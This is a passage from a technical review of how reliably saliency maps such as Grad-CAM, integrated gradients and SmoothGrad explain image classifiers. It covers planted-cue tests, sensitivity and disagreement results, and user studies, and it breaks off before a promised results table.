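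They also trained ten networks to classify scenes. In the first network's training data, a dog appeared in every image of one scene class; in the second's, of two classes; and so on up to all ten. When only the bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten classes had dogs, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's values for the dog closely tracked this decline in the dog's effect on accuracy. The other saliency methods' values changed much less, and guided backpropagation showed the dog's edges for every network.

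Yang and Kim also used two measures of false positives, meaning high values on something unimportant. The first compared the map's value on the pasted object with its value on the scenery that the object covered. For the scene network, the scenery should have the higher value, and it did so most often with Grad-CAM and the vanilla gradient. The vanilla gradient had done poorly on the difference between the two networks, though, so it was better at not marking an irrelevant object than at marking a relevant one.

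For the other measure, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until the network's class scores were almost the same with the dog as without it. Most methods still gave the region much higher values in over 80% of the images, except Grad-CAM and the vanilla gradient. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation clearly highlighted the dog. Yang and Kim think the result casts doubt on multiplying a map by the image, as integrated gradients does.

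Unchanged scores don't quite prove that the dog had no effect. Some of its pixels may raise a score while others lower it by the same amount. Yang and Kim kept only the positive values of each map, so the pixels that raise the score would still appear in it. The comparison between the object network and the scene network doesn't have this weakness.

### A cue that the model has to use

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, made the planted cue the only route to a high accuracy:

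1. Take photographs of two bird species that are easy to confuse.
2. Give each photograph a label at random, so that the bird is no guide to the label.
3. Alter every image with the positive label, for example by adding a watermark, and leave the others as they are.

On a large set of new images, a network that ignores the watermark will get about half the labels right. If a network gets 95% right, it must be using the watermark.

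The team planted five kinds of cue: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted colours, a stripe of random noise, and a watermark. They scored each map by the share of its total absolute value that fell inside the altered region F. With sᵢ as the map's value at pixel i,

share(F) = (sum of |sᵢ| over the pixels in F) / (sum of |sᵢ| over all pixels)

F has to include every place where either class could have a cue, because a missing cue is also evidence. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A network could use only the top of each image and classify the image as negative if there is no watermark there. The correct map for a negative image would then highlight a blank strip at the top, and a test that counted only the bottom watermark would wrongly fail that map.

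Of 100 networks, 70 reached more than 95% accuracy. Their maps should have put nearly all of their total inside the relevant regions, but none of the five methods, which included the vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, did so consistently. The best was a version of SHAP closely related to integrated gradients, with real photographs as its reference images. It put 69% of its total inside these regions, compared with 40% for a uniform map, since the regions covered 40% of the image on average.

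The maps also detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A network must have relied more on the cue as its accuracy rose during training, but the share usually rose only slightly or erratically, except for SHAP with watermarks. SHAP also did better with larger watermarks, but people need the most help with cues that are hard to see.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues made the bird partly informative by keeping the original label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. They worked out how much credit the cue should get from the Shapley value, which averages the gain in accuracy from adding the cue to nothing and from adding it to the bird. A perfect network has an accuracy of 0.5 with no information, 1 with the cue, and at most r with the bird alone. The two gains are therefore 0.5 and at least 1 − r, with an average of at least (1.5 − r)/2. Dividing by the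 total gain of 0.5 gives

credit for the cue ≥ 1.5 − r

If r is 0.8, the cue should get at least 70% of the credit. The vanilla gradient roughly followed this range for watermarks, but not for the other cues.

A share of 1 is too strict a target for some maps. Grad-CAM's grid is coarse, so a peak on a small watermark spreads into its surroundings. High accuracy also shows only that the cue decides the label. The bird's plumage could still change the class score slightly without changing the label, and a faithful map would highlight it slightly. These effects probably don't explain the whole shortfall, because the altered regions were large on average and the networks were almost perfectly accurate.

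Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a saliency method before using it to interpret a real model. The developer first trains a model that is certain to use a known cue, then checks that the method marks that cue.

### Photographs that cannot affect the score

A change to the network's connections can guarantee that some pixels have no effect. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arranged four ImageNet photographs in a 2 by 2 grid and computed a map for the class of one photograph. They tested VGG-11 and ResNet-18, using only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. Each map's score is the share of its positive values that fall in that photograph's cell, so a perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one scores 0.25.

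In the ordinary version of the test, the network processes the whole grid, and any photograph can affect the score. In the disconnected version, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own final layers. The score for the top-left photograph then can't depend on the other three, so any importance the map assigns to them is wrong. Rao and colleagues put a second photograph of the same class at the bottom right to catch methods that mark anything resembling the class.

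| Method | Ordinary grid | Disconnected grid |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | Poor | Near-perfect |
| Guided backpropagation | Poor | Near-perfect |
| Integrated gradients | Poor | Near-perfect |
| Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer | Good | Marks both photographs of the class |

The near-perfect results are limited evidence of faithfulness. The gradient of the score with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero, so these three methods automatically give that pixel a value of zero. Guided backpropagation also passes, although its maps hardly change when the last layer's weights are randomised. The test also can't show whether the values inside the right cell are correct, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge.

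A map can score poorly on the ordinary grid even when it correctly shows what the model used. In one grid, two cells contained dogs of different breeds. Hiding parts of the second dog changed the score for the first dog's breed, so a map that marked both dogs was correct. But on ordinary grids, the pixel-level maps had positive values nearly as often outside the right cell as inside it, and this is more likely to be noise than a sign that the model used the other cells.

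Blurring the maps supports this explanation. After a very wide blur, integrated gradients scored higher than Grad-CAM on VGG-11's ordinary grids. A somewhat narrower blur raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores from 0.34 to 0.80 on VGG-11 and from 0.18 to 0.63 on ResNet-18, so the methods tended to do well and badly on the same grids. The blur slightly lowered the scores on disconnected grids because it spread some of the values into neighbouring cells.

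Blurring improved maps of the gradient multiplied by the image on VGG-11, but not on ResNet-18. The likely reason is batch normalisation, a step in ResNet-18 that centres the values between layers on zero. Rao and colleagues suspected that this scrambles the signs of the pixels' contributions. When they tried a VGG-11 with batch normalisation, blurring didn't help there either.

Grad-CAM also has an easier task than the pixel-level methods, because it explains only the layers after the last feature maps. Integrated gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM on the ordinary grids when applied to those same feature maps instead of the pixels. Grad-CAM did worse than a uniform map when applied at the input.

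### Grad-CAM's averaging step

Grad-CAM highlights the disconnected photograph because it averages the gradients over each feature map. Suppose a layer has a single 2-by-2 feature map, and the class score is twice the value of the top-left cell, regardless of the other cells.

| Cell | Activation | Slope | Grad-CAM | Activation × its own slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Top right | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
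| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average slope is 2/4 = 0.5, and Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by this average. The top-right cell therefore gets 75% of the peak value, even though it has no effect on the score.

In the disconnected grid, a feature map that responds to fur is active on both dogs, but the slope of the score with respect to that map is zero on the dog that can't affect the score. Averaging the slope over the whole map removes this distinction. LayerCAM, which uses the slope at each cell, didn't have this problem.

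Draelos and Carin (2020) proposed a similar remedy in *Use HiResCAM Instead of Grad-CAM for Faithful Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own slope and then adds up the feature maps:

Hᵢⱼ = Σₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ × ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

If a single linear layer turns the feature maps into the class score, each value in the last column of the table is exactly what the corresponding feature-map cell adds to the score. Here the values sum to 8, the whole score.

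When several non-linear layers follow the feature maps, the gradients describe only the effect of small changes, so the values no longer have this exact meaning. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, which used a transformer, HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM on both insertion (0.583 against 0.637) and deletion. HiResCAM removes one known error, but it doesn't improve the map on every test.

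Averaging the gradients over a feature map loses no information in the last layer of a network that ends in global average pooling, because the gradient is the same in every cell of the map. Yang and Kim used only networks of this kind, so their favourable results for Grad-CAM are weak evidence of how it behaves on other designs. ResNet-18 normally ends in the same way, but Rao and colleagues gave each photograph its own final layers, which made the gradients differ between cells. The gradients can also differ between cells in an unmodified VGG-16.

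In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) found that CAM-type maps can highlight a region that the network cannot use. This can happen because a feature map can be active in a region even if later layers discard that part of the map. Covering a highlighted region and recomputing the class score can test whether the network uses it, though the covering itself may also affect the score.

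### When the user does and doesn't know the cue

In these tests the experimenter knows where to look, but a developer checking a real model usually doesn't know whether it has learned a shortcut, or which one.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs after placing every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then assigned 97% of empty backgrounds to the animal they had been paired with, so it had learned to use the background. The team compared the network's saliency maps with two masks. One mask marks the whole background evenly and leaves out the animal. The other weights the background by the map that the same method produces when no animal is present. The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between the maps and each mask.

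| Method | Even background mask | Weighted background mask |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 0.063 | 0.89 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can reveal a background cue. The first four methods in the table do similarly well, with integrated gradients slightly ahead. But the score for squared SmoothGrad depends almost entirely on the mask. It is by far the lowest of the five with the even mask and the highest with the weighted one.

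The weighted mask is also a lenient test, because part of the answer each method is scored against comes from the method itself. An edge detector would mark the same bamboo stems with or without a dog in front of them, so it could get a high score without using the network.

Zhou and colleagues object that the right answer is also uncertain. They found that a network trained on this dataset could classify accurately from the animal alone, from the background alone or from both. The network had therefore learned to use the backgrounds without necessarily learning to ignore the animals. Even a map that marks only the background may reveal the animal, because the unmarked area has the animal's shape.

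*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* also showed people photographs, a model's predictions and maps from one of three methods, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for sale. With the vanilla gradient or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal dog-breed model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both models. Most participants noticed that the maps for the faulty model marked something unexpected, but some recommended that model anyway.

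*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) compared known cues with unknown ones, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. Each faulty model learned to associate one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

The researchers checked the models without using any maps. They took images that a model had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They classed a model as faulty if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. This test gives direct evidence that the cue changes the prediction, which the bird-and-dog experiment lacked.

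They then compared maps from the vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation in three situations:

- *The user knows the cue.* The map for an image containing the cue should match a mask of the cue.
- *The user doesn't know the cue and has only ordinary images.* The maps from the faulty model should differ from those of a normal model, or the user has no reason to be suspicious.
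- *The model is normal but the image contains the cue.* The map should not resemble the one from the faulty model, or the user may reject a sound model.

The methods could detect the tag and the stripes when the cue was known, but they were less effective for the blurred background. None of them reliably revealed a model's reliance on an unknown cue. They also marked the cue for models that didn't rely on it.

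A faithful map can still fail to reveal an unknown cue. A model that relies on a hospital tag when one is present may use the bones when there is no tag, and a faithful map of an untagged X-ray would then look normal. No map can show a model's use of something that is absent from the image, unless the model uses the absence itself as evidence. The false alarms are harder to reconcile with faithfulness, because a tag has sharp edges and high contrast, and some of these methods are known to reproduce such features whatever the model does with them.

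Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues and didn't tell the other. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the predictions. SmoothGrad didn't help either group detect the faulty models. The researchers found evidence that only TCAV, the method based on user-defined concepts, helped, and only when participants had been told about the cues and the cues were visible.

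They advise using saliency maps to confirm a specific suspicion about a visible cue, by computing the map on images that contain the cue and for the class it seems tied to. But a user who already suspects a tag can add it to some images and see whether the predictions change. Zhou and colleagues point out that comparing predictions with and without a known cue measures its effect directly, which leaves finding unknown cues as the main reason to use a map.

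### The doctor-or-nurse classifier

Selvaraju and colleagues did make such a discovery with Grad-CAM. They trained a VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each word from an image search engine. The model did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on the test images. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the model labelled some female doctors as nurses and some male nurses as doctors.

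The team then examined the training data and found that men appeared in 78% of the doctor images and women in 93% of the nurse images. The team added images of male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images per class the same, and retrained the model. Its accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%.

This is better evidence of usefulness than a high localisation score, because the maps suggested a specific fault, the data confirmed it, and correcting the data improved the model. The maps didn't have to be accurate to the pixel, since a coarse patch over the face was enough to point to the fault. The network was a VGG-16, one of the designs in which Grad-CAM's averaging can mislead.

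This is only one case, though, and no comparison group worked without maps. A list of the errors might have revealed the same pattern, since the misclassified doctors were women and the misclassified nurses were men. Hair and faces are also easy to see and name. A model that relied on image compression or a slight blur would have been much harder to diagnose from a highlighted region.

### What complete maps cannot settle

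Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. The limit applies even when the software computes integrated gradients perfectly. A method is linear if its map for a sum of simpler models is the sum of their maps.

A model with one pixel shows the problem. Let the reference be 0 and the pixel's value 1, and compare two models:

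- Model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 as the pixel goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 1 as the pixel goes from 0.5 to 1.

Both outputs change by 1 in total, and the values in a complete map must add up to that change, so the pixel gets a value of 1 for both models. Integrated gradients computes this value by averaging the slopes, which are 1 throughout for model A, and 4 and then −2 for model B. But making the pixel slightly darker lowers model A's output and raises model B's, so a user can't tell from the value of 1 which way the output will move.

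Linearity extends the argument to models that take many pixels as input. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, then replacing one pixel's function with another that has the same total change but the opposite slope near the image leaves the map exactly the same.

The theorem assumes that the model could be any member of a class rich enough to contain such pairs, a condition neural networks easily meet. Under that assumption, a complete and linear map can be no better than random guessing on some questions about how the model behaves, including whether a small change to a pixel would raise or lower the output. The theorem doesn't show how often trained networks behave like model B, so integrated gradients could still be informative about many of them.

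The vanilla gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. In this example, it correctly gives 1 for model A and −2 for model B, but it doesn't measure how much either output changed from the reference. SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM aren't generally complete either, but falling outside the theorem doesn't make a method reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model, then testing that by running the model repeatedly on suitably altered inputs.

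## How far a map changes when the prediction does not

Tests with planted evidence require the experimenter to know the right answer. A user who doesn't know it can still change something that doesn't affect the prediction, recompute the map and see how much the map changes. The user can alter the image, the way the software encodes it, or a setting of the saliency method. A large change in the map shows which details are too unstable to rely on, though it doesn't prove that the map was wrong.

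### Adding a constant to every image

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the numbers that enter a network without changing what the network computes. They started with an MNIST classifier that expects pixel values from 0 to 1. They subtracted 1 from every pixel of every image, then corrected the first layer's biases, which are the constants that the neurons add to their weighted sums. If a neuron has weights w and bias b₁, and m is the shift, its new bias is

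b₂ = b₁ − wᵀm

The neuron now computes wᵀ(x + m) + b₁ − wᵀm, which equals the original wᵀx + b₁. The later layers therefore receive the same values, and the two networks' scores match for every digit.

Suppose a network has one ReLU neuron with weights of 2 and 1 and no bias. Its input image has a white pixel followed by a black one.

| | Original network | Shifted network |
|---|---|---|
| Image | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
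| Bias | 0 | 3 |
| Score | 2 | 2 |
| Vanilla gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, reference of zeros | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

The gradient and guided backpropagation maps don't change because they depend only on the weights and on which ReLUs are active, and the shift affects neither. Kindermans and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM, but its map can't change either, since it uses only activations and gradients from after the first layer, which the shift doesn't alter. SmoothGrad behaves like whichever method it averages.

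Integrated gradients with a reference of zeros moves all the credit from the white pixel to the black one when the encoding is shifted. Zero means black in the original encoding and white in the shifted one, so the two maps measure change from different images. If the user shifts the reference along with the photographs, the map stays the same. The choice of reference matters in ordinary use because many classifiers expect images with an average colour already subtracted, so a reference of zeros represents that colour instead of black.

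Using the lowest pixel value in the dataset as the reference solved the problem for a uniform shift, but not when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern to every image. The network again compensated exactly, but the checks appeared in the integrated gradients maps with both references. Adding 1 to only the second pixel has a similar effect in the two-pixel network. The lowest value is still 0, but black is now 1 at that pixel, and the map becomes (1.33, 0.67), so a black pixel receives a third of the attribution.

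People are unlikely to add a checkered pattern to their photographs by accident. A uniform shift is more realistic, and the remedy is to choose a picture as the reference, then encode it exactly like the photographs.

### Changing the reference image

Even a correctly encoded reference is a choice. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) use a medical model with blood sugar as an input to explain the problem with a reference of zero. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, so the model should predict a high risk, but the map attributes none of the prediction to blood sugar. In the same way, a black reference leaves the black pixels of a photograph blank in the map.

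Choosing another colour for the reference only moves the blind spot to that colour. Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives:

| Reference | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The valid value farthest from each pixel's own | No pixel has a distance of zero | It contains a lot of information about the photograph |
| A blurred copy of the photograph | It removes detail in a way that people recognise as missing information | Pixels that resemble their neighbours get little credit |
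| Random pixel values | It has no single blind colour | Some pixels match the reference by chance |
| An average over many random references | Chance matches mostly average out | It takes more computation |
| An average over many training images | The references are real photographs | It takes more computation, and the map depends on the training set |

They then removed the highest-ranked pixels from 1,000 images that the Inception V4 network had classified correctly. Random references and training images did better than most of the others. The blurred reference did as well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a removal test can favour a map that represents missing pixels the same way the test does. When they instead removed a box around each map's centre of mass, every reference did about equally well, and only slightly better than random noise. They found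 no single best reference.

Two integrated gradients maps with different references can both be correct. One might divide up the difference between the scores for the photograph and a black image, and the other the difference between the scores for the photograph and a blurred copy. A reader who sees only "integrated gradients" in a caption doesn't know which difference the map explains.

### Why the gradient turns while the score stays still

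Changing the photograph itself can alter a map just as much. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) randomly raised or lowered every pixel in 512 ImageNet images by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In the maps for SqueezeNet, a small classifier, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. This was true of the vanilla gradient, integrated gradients and a related method, DeepLIFT.

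A thousand pixels are about 2% of a 224 by 224 image, so two unrelated rankings would share about 2% of their top thousand pixels. The maps kept much more than that. The random changes also left each map's overall shape largely intact, so they mostly affected individual pixels and small patches.

Someone can also deliberately alter an image so that its map changes drastically while the prediction stays the same. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed this for six methods, including the vanilla gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, using 100 ImageNet images for each. VGG-16's classification stayed the same for every image, and the median change in its output was about 0.001. Ghorbani and colleagues found integrated gradients the hardest to disturb of the three methods they tested, though still vulnerable.

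Both teams trace the problem to curvature. If δ is a small change to the image x, the new gradient is approximately

gradient at x + δ ≈ gradient at x + Hδ

The Hessian matrix, H, records how fast each component of the gradient changes as each input changes. In a linear model H is zero, so the map never changes. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its gradient can jump where two pieces meet.

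A network with two input pixels can score an image by the larger pixel value using one ReLU: x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The images (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) look the same to a person, and both score 1.01. The gradient is (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second, so all the importance moves from one pixel to the other.

The gradient is always at right angles to the line of equal score, just as the steepest way up a hill is at right angles to the contour line. In this example the contour has a sharp corner, and moving around it turns the gradient by 90 degrees without changing the score. A photograph leaves far more room for such turns than two pixels do, because tiny changes to its 150,528 numbers can add up to a large change inside the network. Ghorbani and colleagues found that maps for the small CIFAR-10 images were harder to disturb than maps for ImageNet photographs, as this explanation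 predicts.

### What smoothing does

Rounding off the corner makes the gradient turn more slowly. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth curve called softplus when they compute the map:

softplus(x) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βx))

A large β gives almost a ReLU, and a small β gives a gentle bend. For such a network they prove that, between two nearby images with the same score,

change in the gradient's direction ≤ λ × d ≤ β × C × d

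Here d is the distance between the images along the surface of equal score, λ is the greatest curvature of that surface nearby, and C depends on the weights. A smaller β therefore lowers the limit on how far the map can turn. Two nearly identical photographs can have very different maps because d can be much longer than the straight-line distance between them.

SmoothGrad has a similar effect because its noisy copies of the input fall on both sides of the corner. For a network with one layer, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that averaging the gradient over a suitable, nearly normal distribution of noise gives exactly the softplus gradient. In deeper networks the two kinds of map look alike but are not identical. Both were much harder to disturb than unsmoothed maps, and the softplus version needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy.

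With a very large number of noisy copies, the two-pixel example gives:

| Map | Image (1.01, 1) | Image (1, 1.01) | Image (1.2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) | (0.92, 0.08) |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | (0.61, 0.39) |

The first two columns show the benefit of smoothing, and the last shows the drawback. At (1.2, 1), a small change to the second pixel has no effect on the score, yet heavy smoothing gives that pixel 39% of the importance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes SmoothGrad, when the gradients keep their signs, as the exact gradient of a different model, whose output is the original model's output averaged over the noise. More noise makes the map steadier but less specific to the particular image, because the map then describes a wider neighbourhood around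 it.

The evidence on whether this makes a map less faithful looks contradictory at first. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) found that smoothing made maps steadier when the network was retrained with different random choices, but moved them further from the original gradient. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, found that moderate smoothing usually made maps both steadier and more faithful. They measured faithfulness by how well the map Φ predicts the fall in the score when someone subtracts a sizeable change I from the image:

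infidelity = average of [I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

Suppose the change lowers the first pixel by 0.5 at (1.01, 1). The vanilla gradient predicts that the score will fall by 0.5, but it falls by only 0.01 because the second pixel is then the larger one. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 predicts a fall of 0.26, which reduces the squared error from 0.24 to 0.06. The two findings are therefore compatible. Smoothing moves a map away from the slopes at one exact point, and those slopes may be a poor guide to the effect of anything larger than a tiny change.

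### When the model itself is unstable

Ghorbani and colleagues themselves give the best defence of an unstable map. The gradient correctly measures how the score responds to tiny changes in an image, both before and after the image is altered. If the two maps differ, the network responds differently at the two images, so in the two-pixel example (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both correct.

I think this defence succeeds, but it covers less than a user usually needs. Someone who asks why a classifier labelled a scan malignant wants an answer that also holds for the same scan with slightly different sensor noise. A map can be exact for one input and still mislead the user about how the model behaves on similar inputs. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cautions that gradients are often less stable than the model they explain, and that a gradient describes a model completely only where the model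 is linear.

The defence doesn't apply to the constant-shift test. The two networks in that test compute the same function, so instability in the model can't explain the difference between their maps.

Some instability does come from the model. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) compares Grad-CAM maps from ResNets that share a basic design but were trained differently. Standard training adjusts a network to predict the right class probabilities, while supervised contrastive training adjusts it to produce similar internal representations for images of the same class. The contrastive networks' maps changed less when the image was slightly altered. But they also differed less from class to class, so they may be steadier partly because they carry less information about the class.

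### How much the methods disagree

Switching from one saliency method to another also leaves the prediction unchanged. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, computed maps for 1,449 PASCAL VOC photographs with a ResNet-18. The rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. They used 400 steps for integrated gradients and 200 noisy copies for SmoothGrad, so the low correlation is unlikely to be due to too little computation.

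By contrast, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP, which both hide parts of the image and fit a simple model to the results, was 0.90. Both ranked whole regions taken from the dataset's object outlines, and methods can agree on the order of a few regions much more easily than on the order of tens of thousands of pixels. The two figures also compare different pairs of methods, so they don't show that region-based methods are more accurate.

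The methods disagree partly because they are defined differently. Integrated gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by the input's distance from the reference, and SmoothGrad on the vanilla gradient doesn't. On a dataset with seven features for each criminal defendant, Krishna and colleagues found that the vanilla gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) found the same split on brain scans, with a correlation of −0.35 between the vanilla gradient and integrated gradients in one case. Agreement within either pair is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the two methods in each pair share most of their arithmetic.

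Differences between coarse maps can be easier to interpret than differences between finer ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, a related method that doesn't use gradients, on blood cells infected with malaria. With one network, the two maps were similar at the centre of the cell and differed near the parasite's outer boundary. The differences between integrated gradients and SHAP looked like salt-and-pepper noise.

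Removal tests don't always show which map to use. In the breast MRI study, Poolpol and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had similar scores but noticeably different maps for scans without a lesion. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) found that Grad-CAM maps were consistent within one network design but agreed only weakly to moderately across designs trained for the same task. The differing maps could still be faithful, since different networks may use different evidence.

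Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they often encountered such disagreements. In a separate survey, half of the answers about how to resolve them described an arbitrary choice, such as using a favourite method. Another 36% amounted to not knowing, and only 14% mentioned measuring faithfulness.

### Checks for a single map

A user can try the following checks on one photograph, keeping the model fixed:

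- **Other references.** For integrated gradients, compare a black, a white and a blurred reference, and an average over some training images. If an object appears only when the reference has a different colour, the first map had a blind spot.
- **Other noise seeds.** Run SmoothGrad twice with fresh noise. If the maps differ, use more copies. The variance of the gradient across the copies, a map known as VarGrad, shows where the gradient is least steady.
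- **Other layers.** Compute Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and the one before it. Some loss of focus is normal, but if the hottest area moves to another object, hide each area in turn and see which one changes the score.
- **Slightly changed images.** Move the photograph by a few pixels, compute the map and move it back before comparing. Then do the same with faint noise. Leave out any copy whose class score changed noticeably, because its map may have good reason to differ.

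For the last check, Yeh and colleagues use the largest change in the map across all images y within a small distance r of the original:

max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖, for ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

In practice, researchers estimate the largest change in the map from random samples, which can miss the worst case. Dividing the change by ‖Φ(x)‖ prevents a map with small values from seeming stable only because of its scale. *Beyond Accuracy* instead uses the rank correlation between the maps of clean and corrupted images.

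The comparison should match the level of detail the user will rely on. A user who only wants to know whether the map marks the dog or the book can add up the values in each region and ignore how they shift between individual pixels, but a user interpreting the edge of a lesion has to take those shifts into account.

A map that never changes has a max-sensitivity of zero but may still be useless. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, warn that a map can look convincing and come out the same every time, yet be unrelated to what the model responds to. The user should therefore also run the last-layer randomisation check.

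## Whether the maps help people judge a model

Most users look at a saliency map to decide whether to believe a classifier, and experiments with people can measure whether the map helps. Three claims need separate evidence: that people like the maps, that people do better at some task with the maps, and that the maps are faithful. For example, a faithful map might still be too cluttered to use.

### The first experiments with Grad-CAM

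The 2016 Grad-CAM paper reports two experiments with online workers, using AlexNet, VGG-16 and PASCAL VOC photographs. In one, each photograph contained exactly two kinds of object, and 43 workers were shown a map made for one kind and asked which it depicted. They were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation, no better than guessing, and 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM. The guided backpropagation result fits the randomisation results, in which the method's maps hardly depended on the class.

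The other experiment tested whether people could pick out the more accurate of two networks, VGG-16. For each photograph, 54 workers saw a map from each network and rated which network was more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2, where 1 meant "slightly more reliable". Both networks had labelled every photograph correctly, so only the maps differed. The average rating was 1.27 in favour of VGG-16 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

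The study compared only two networks, so any visible difference between their maps could have produced this result. If VGG-16's maps just had cleaner outlines, workers would have preferred them even if the outlines had nothing to do with accuracy.

### Spotting the model's mistakes

Later experiments added harder controls. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay users a photograph with ResNet-34's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else. The other groups also saw one of the following:

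- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the class score
- a map from a salient-object detector, which marks the main object without using the classifier
- the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph, as measured by the network's own features.

The network classified a third of the photographs correctly and a third incorrectly, and the remaining third had tiny changes designed to fool it. The table gives the share of correct judgements.

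| What users saw besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM made almost no difference to how well people judged the model, while the similar images helped most. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either extremal perturbation or the similar images than with only the model's confidence score. A heatmap usually covered part of the dog without showing which feature mattered.

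The maps look better when the results exclude doctored photographs and are weighted by how often each remaining kind occurs in ImageNet. With this weighting, accepting every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people with heatmaps were right up to 88.8% of the time. But the heatmap groups include the salient-object detector, so some of the gain may come from pointing at the object rather than from explaining the classifier.

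Nguyen and colleagues also compared each map's localisation scores with how well people judged the photograph. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and close to zero in all other cases. A map that fits the object's box well is therefore not much more useful for this task than one that fits it poorly. The main study has no results for the vanilla gradient or integrated gradients, because the team dropped both after a pilot study in which their maps were too noisy to help.

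*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested Grad-CAM and three other kinds of explanation on 950 people, 50 for each combination of method and task. Participants never saw the names of the predicted classes, so they had to rely on the explanations. In one task, they saw a single prediction with its map and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. In another, they saw maps for four possible classes and picked the map for the true class, then the map for the class they thought the model had chosen. The table gives the Grad-CAM results.

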